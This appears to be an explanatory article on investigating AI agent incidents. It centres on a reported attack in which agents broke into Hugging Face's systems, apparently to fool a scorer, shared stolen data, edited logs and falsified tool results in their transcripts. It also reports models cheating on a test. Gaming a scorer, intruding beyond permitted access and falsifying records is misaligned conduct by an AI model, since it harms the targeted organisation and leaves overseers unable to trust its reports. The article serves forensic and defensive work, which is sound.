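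The investigators sometimes took a while to notice GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they found no case of this.

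The choice of records mattered as much as how the investigators read them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen mainly by searching for signs of the break-in, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators later received a much fuller set. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found a likely author for 99 and the exact action for 93, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

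They did not learn that some records were false until they had the fuller set. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had interfered with the software that ran its tool calls, so the transcript showed a false result or a command that never ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to help fool the scorer rather than people. They might have missed a larger, more careful falsification. They found no evidence that agents had tried to manipulate their own written reasoning.

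### How far to trust the conclusion about motive

Wijk and colleagues write only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer. They are less confident in their account than they would be in an account of a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand, and they had no time to check the motive labels carefully.

The general conclusion still looks well supported, because the agents' reasoning, messages and actions agree. Before the attack, hundreds of agents had spent days working on ways to deceive the scorer. One of the main organisers of that work asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. The 60% to 30% split is much weaker evidence, because it depends on a single model's judgement of motives that are hard to separate.

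OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds less independent support than it might seem to, because work by METR and Redwood Research (Greenblatt's employer) informed OpenAI's analysis, according to the report. The report also names the security company CrowdStrike among the outside advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the report before publication and didn't check its claims.

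An obvious experiment would be to tell the agents that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. Outside investigators couldn't run it because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, closing it even to its own researchers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but models of similar size can behave differently.

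The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Testing this explanation would require examining the training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an inquiry that also traced misbehaviour to particular training runs could take weeks or months.

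### Which agent, and which step?

Some researchers have built benchmarks for finding the cause of a failure. Who&When, an early example from 2025, uses logs of tasks that a team of agents failed to test whether a method can identify which agent was responsible and at which step. Identifying the step from the log alone is hard, and Shah cites a success rate of 14%.

The methods Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 did better, but on different runs with different labels, so the gap doesn't show how much methods improved in a year.

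A benchmark of this kind needs one correct answer for each failure, and the Hugging Face attack doesn't have one. One agent set up the main message board, another found working passwords, and a third gained deeper access to Hugging Face's systems. Removing the agent that set up the main board would probably have changed little, because other agents had already been using a different board for about five hours when it did so.

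### When a rerun is not a repeat

Investigators learn little from a single rerun because a model picks its tokens partly at random. Many reruns show how often the agent updates supplier 417's account, but that rate applies to Friday's incident only if the conditions match. Investigators should therefore start by rerunning the situation unchanged. If the agent almost never makes the update in those reruns, either Friday's update was a rare event or the reconstruction is missing something that mattered.

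The outside world will have changed since Friday. Supplier 417's record now contains the new account number, so an agent that looks it up today will find nothing to correct. The agent may also have saved a note about the payment, and someone may have edited the web pages it read. In the Hugging Face case, the stolen passwords no longer worked, and the other agents had stopped. An investigator can avoid this problem by replaying the recorded tool results, but only while the rerun follows the original path. If the agent asks for a file it didn't open on Friday, there is no recorded result to replay, so somebody has to supply one.

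The provider may have changed the model too. Substituting a closely related model is risky because it may behave differently. In the secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 6%. In the test with the funding email, Kimi K2.5 often warned investors and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. A newer model might ignore white text that Friday's model obeyed, and an investigator who used it would wrongly rule out the invoice as the cause.

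### What to keep, and what it costs

A later inquiry needs records that let someone reconstruct the situation and check that nobody has altered them. For the payments agent, these would be the most useful:

| Record | What it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context window at every step | Rerunning the step with one thing changed | Holds messages, invoices and bank details |
| The full written reasoning | Listing explanations and finding where behaviour turned | The provider may not release it |
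| Every tool call and result, with the time | Replaying the outside world | Holds whatever the agent read |
| The model version and sampling settings | Running the same model in the same way | Almost nothing |
| Old versions of memory, with each write and retrieval | Following a note back to its source | Keeps text that users may want deleted |
| Messages to and from other agents | Finding influence from outside the run | Volume, when there are many agents |
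| A copy of the files and software the agent could use | Answering new requests during a rerun | Much more storage |

At least one copy of these records should be out of the agent's reach. Some of the Hugging Face agents edited the log files they could find, which had no effect on the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those separately. But the transcripts still contained false tool results, because the agents had changed the results before they were recorded. The company can guard against this by comparing its trace with records kept by the other party, such as the bank's list of payments.

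Recording when an agent acts is easier than working it out later. The Hugging Face transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In a test against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Errors that large could reverse the order of two events.

Text takes up little space. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each (an invented figure), they would take up about 26 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Activations take up far more. For a model with 60 layers and 8,000 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, a context window of 6,000 tokens takes up about 24 kilobytes as text and nearly 6 gigabytes as activations. It makes more sense to recompute activations from the saved text than to store them.

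Privacy is the bigger problem. A full trace of the accounts department's work would contain suppliers' bank details, clerks' messages and anything personal in the emails the agent sorted. The trace of an attack may also contain stolen data. The Hugging Face agents, for example, shared private database records on their message board. Keeping all of this for years would create a better target for thieves than the payments system.

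A company could delete most full traces after a few months and preserve the relevant ones as soon as somebody complains. It has to keep traces for at least as long as entries stay in the agent's memory. For older sessions, the company could keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. Investigators couldn't recover the text from the fingerprint, but they could use it to check whether a copy from someone else's files was genuine.

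The records in the table don't preserve the model itself, so a company that uses a closed model can keep all of them and still be unable to rerun Friday's payment if the provider retires that version first. The company could ask for a contract that keeps the version available for some months after withdrawal, at least for investigations. If the model is dangerous, the provider will have good reason to restrict it, as OpenAI did after the attack, and investigators would then need supervised access to the restricted copy.
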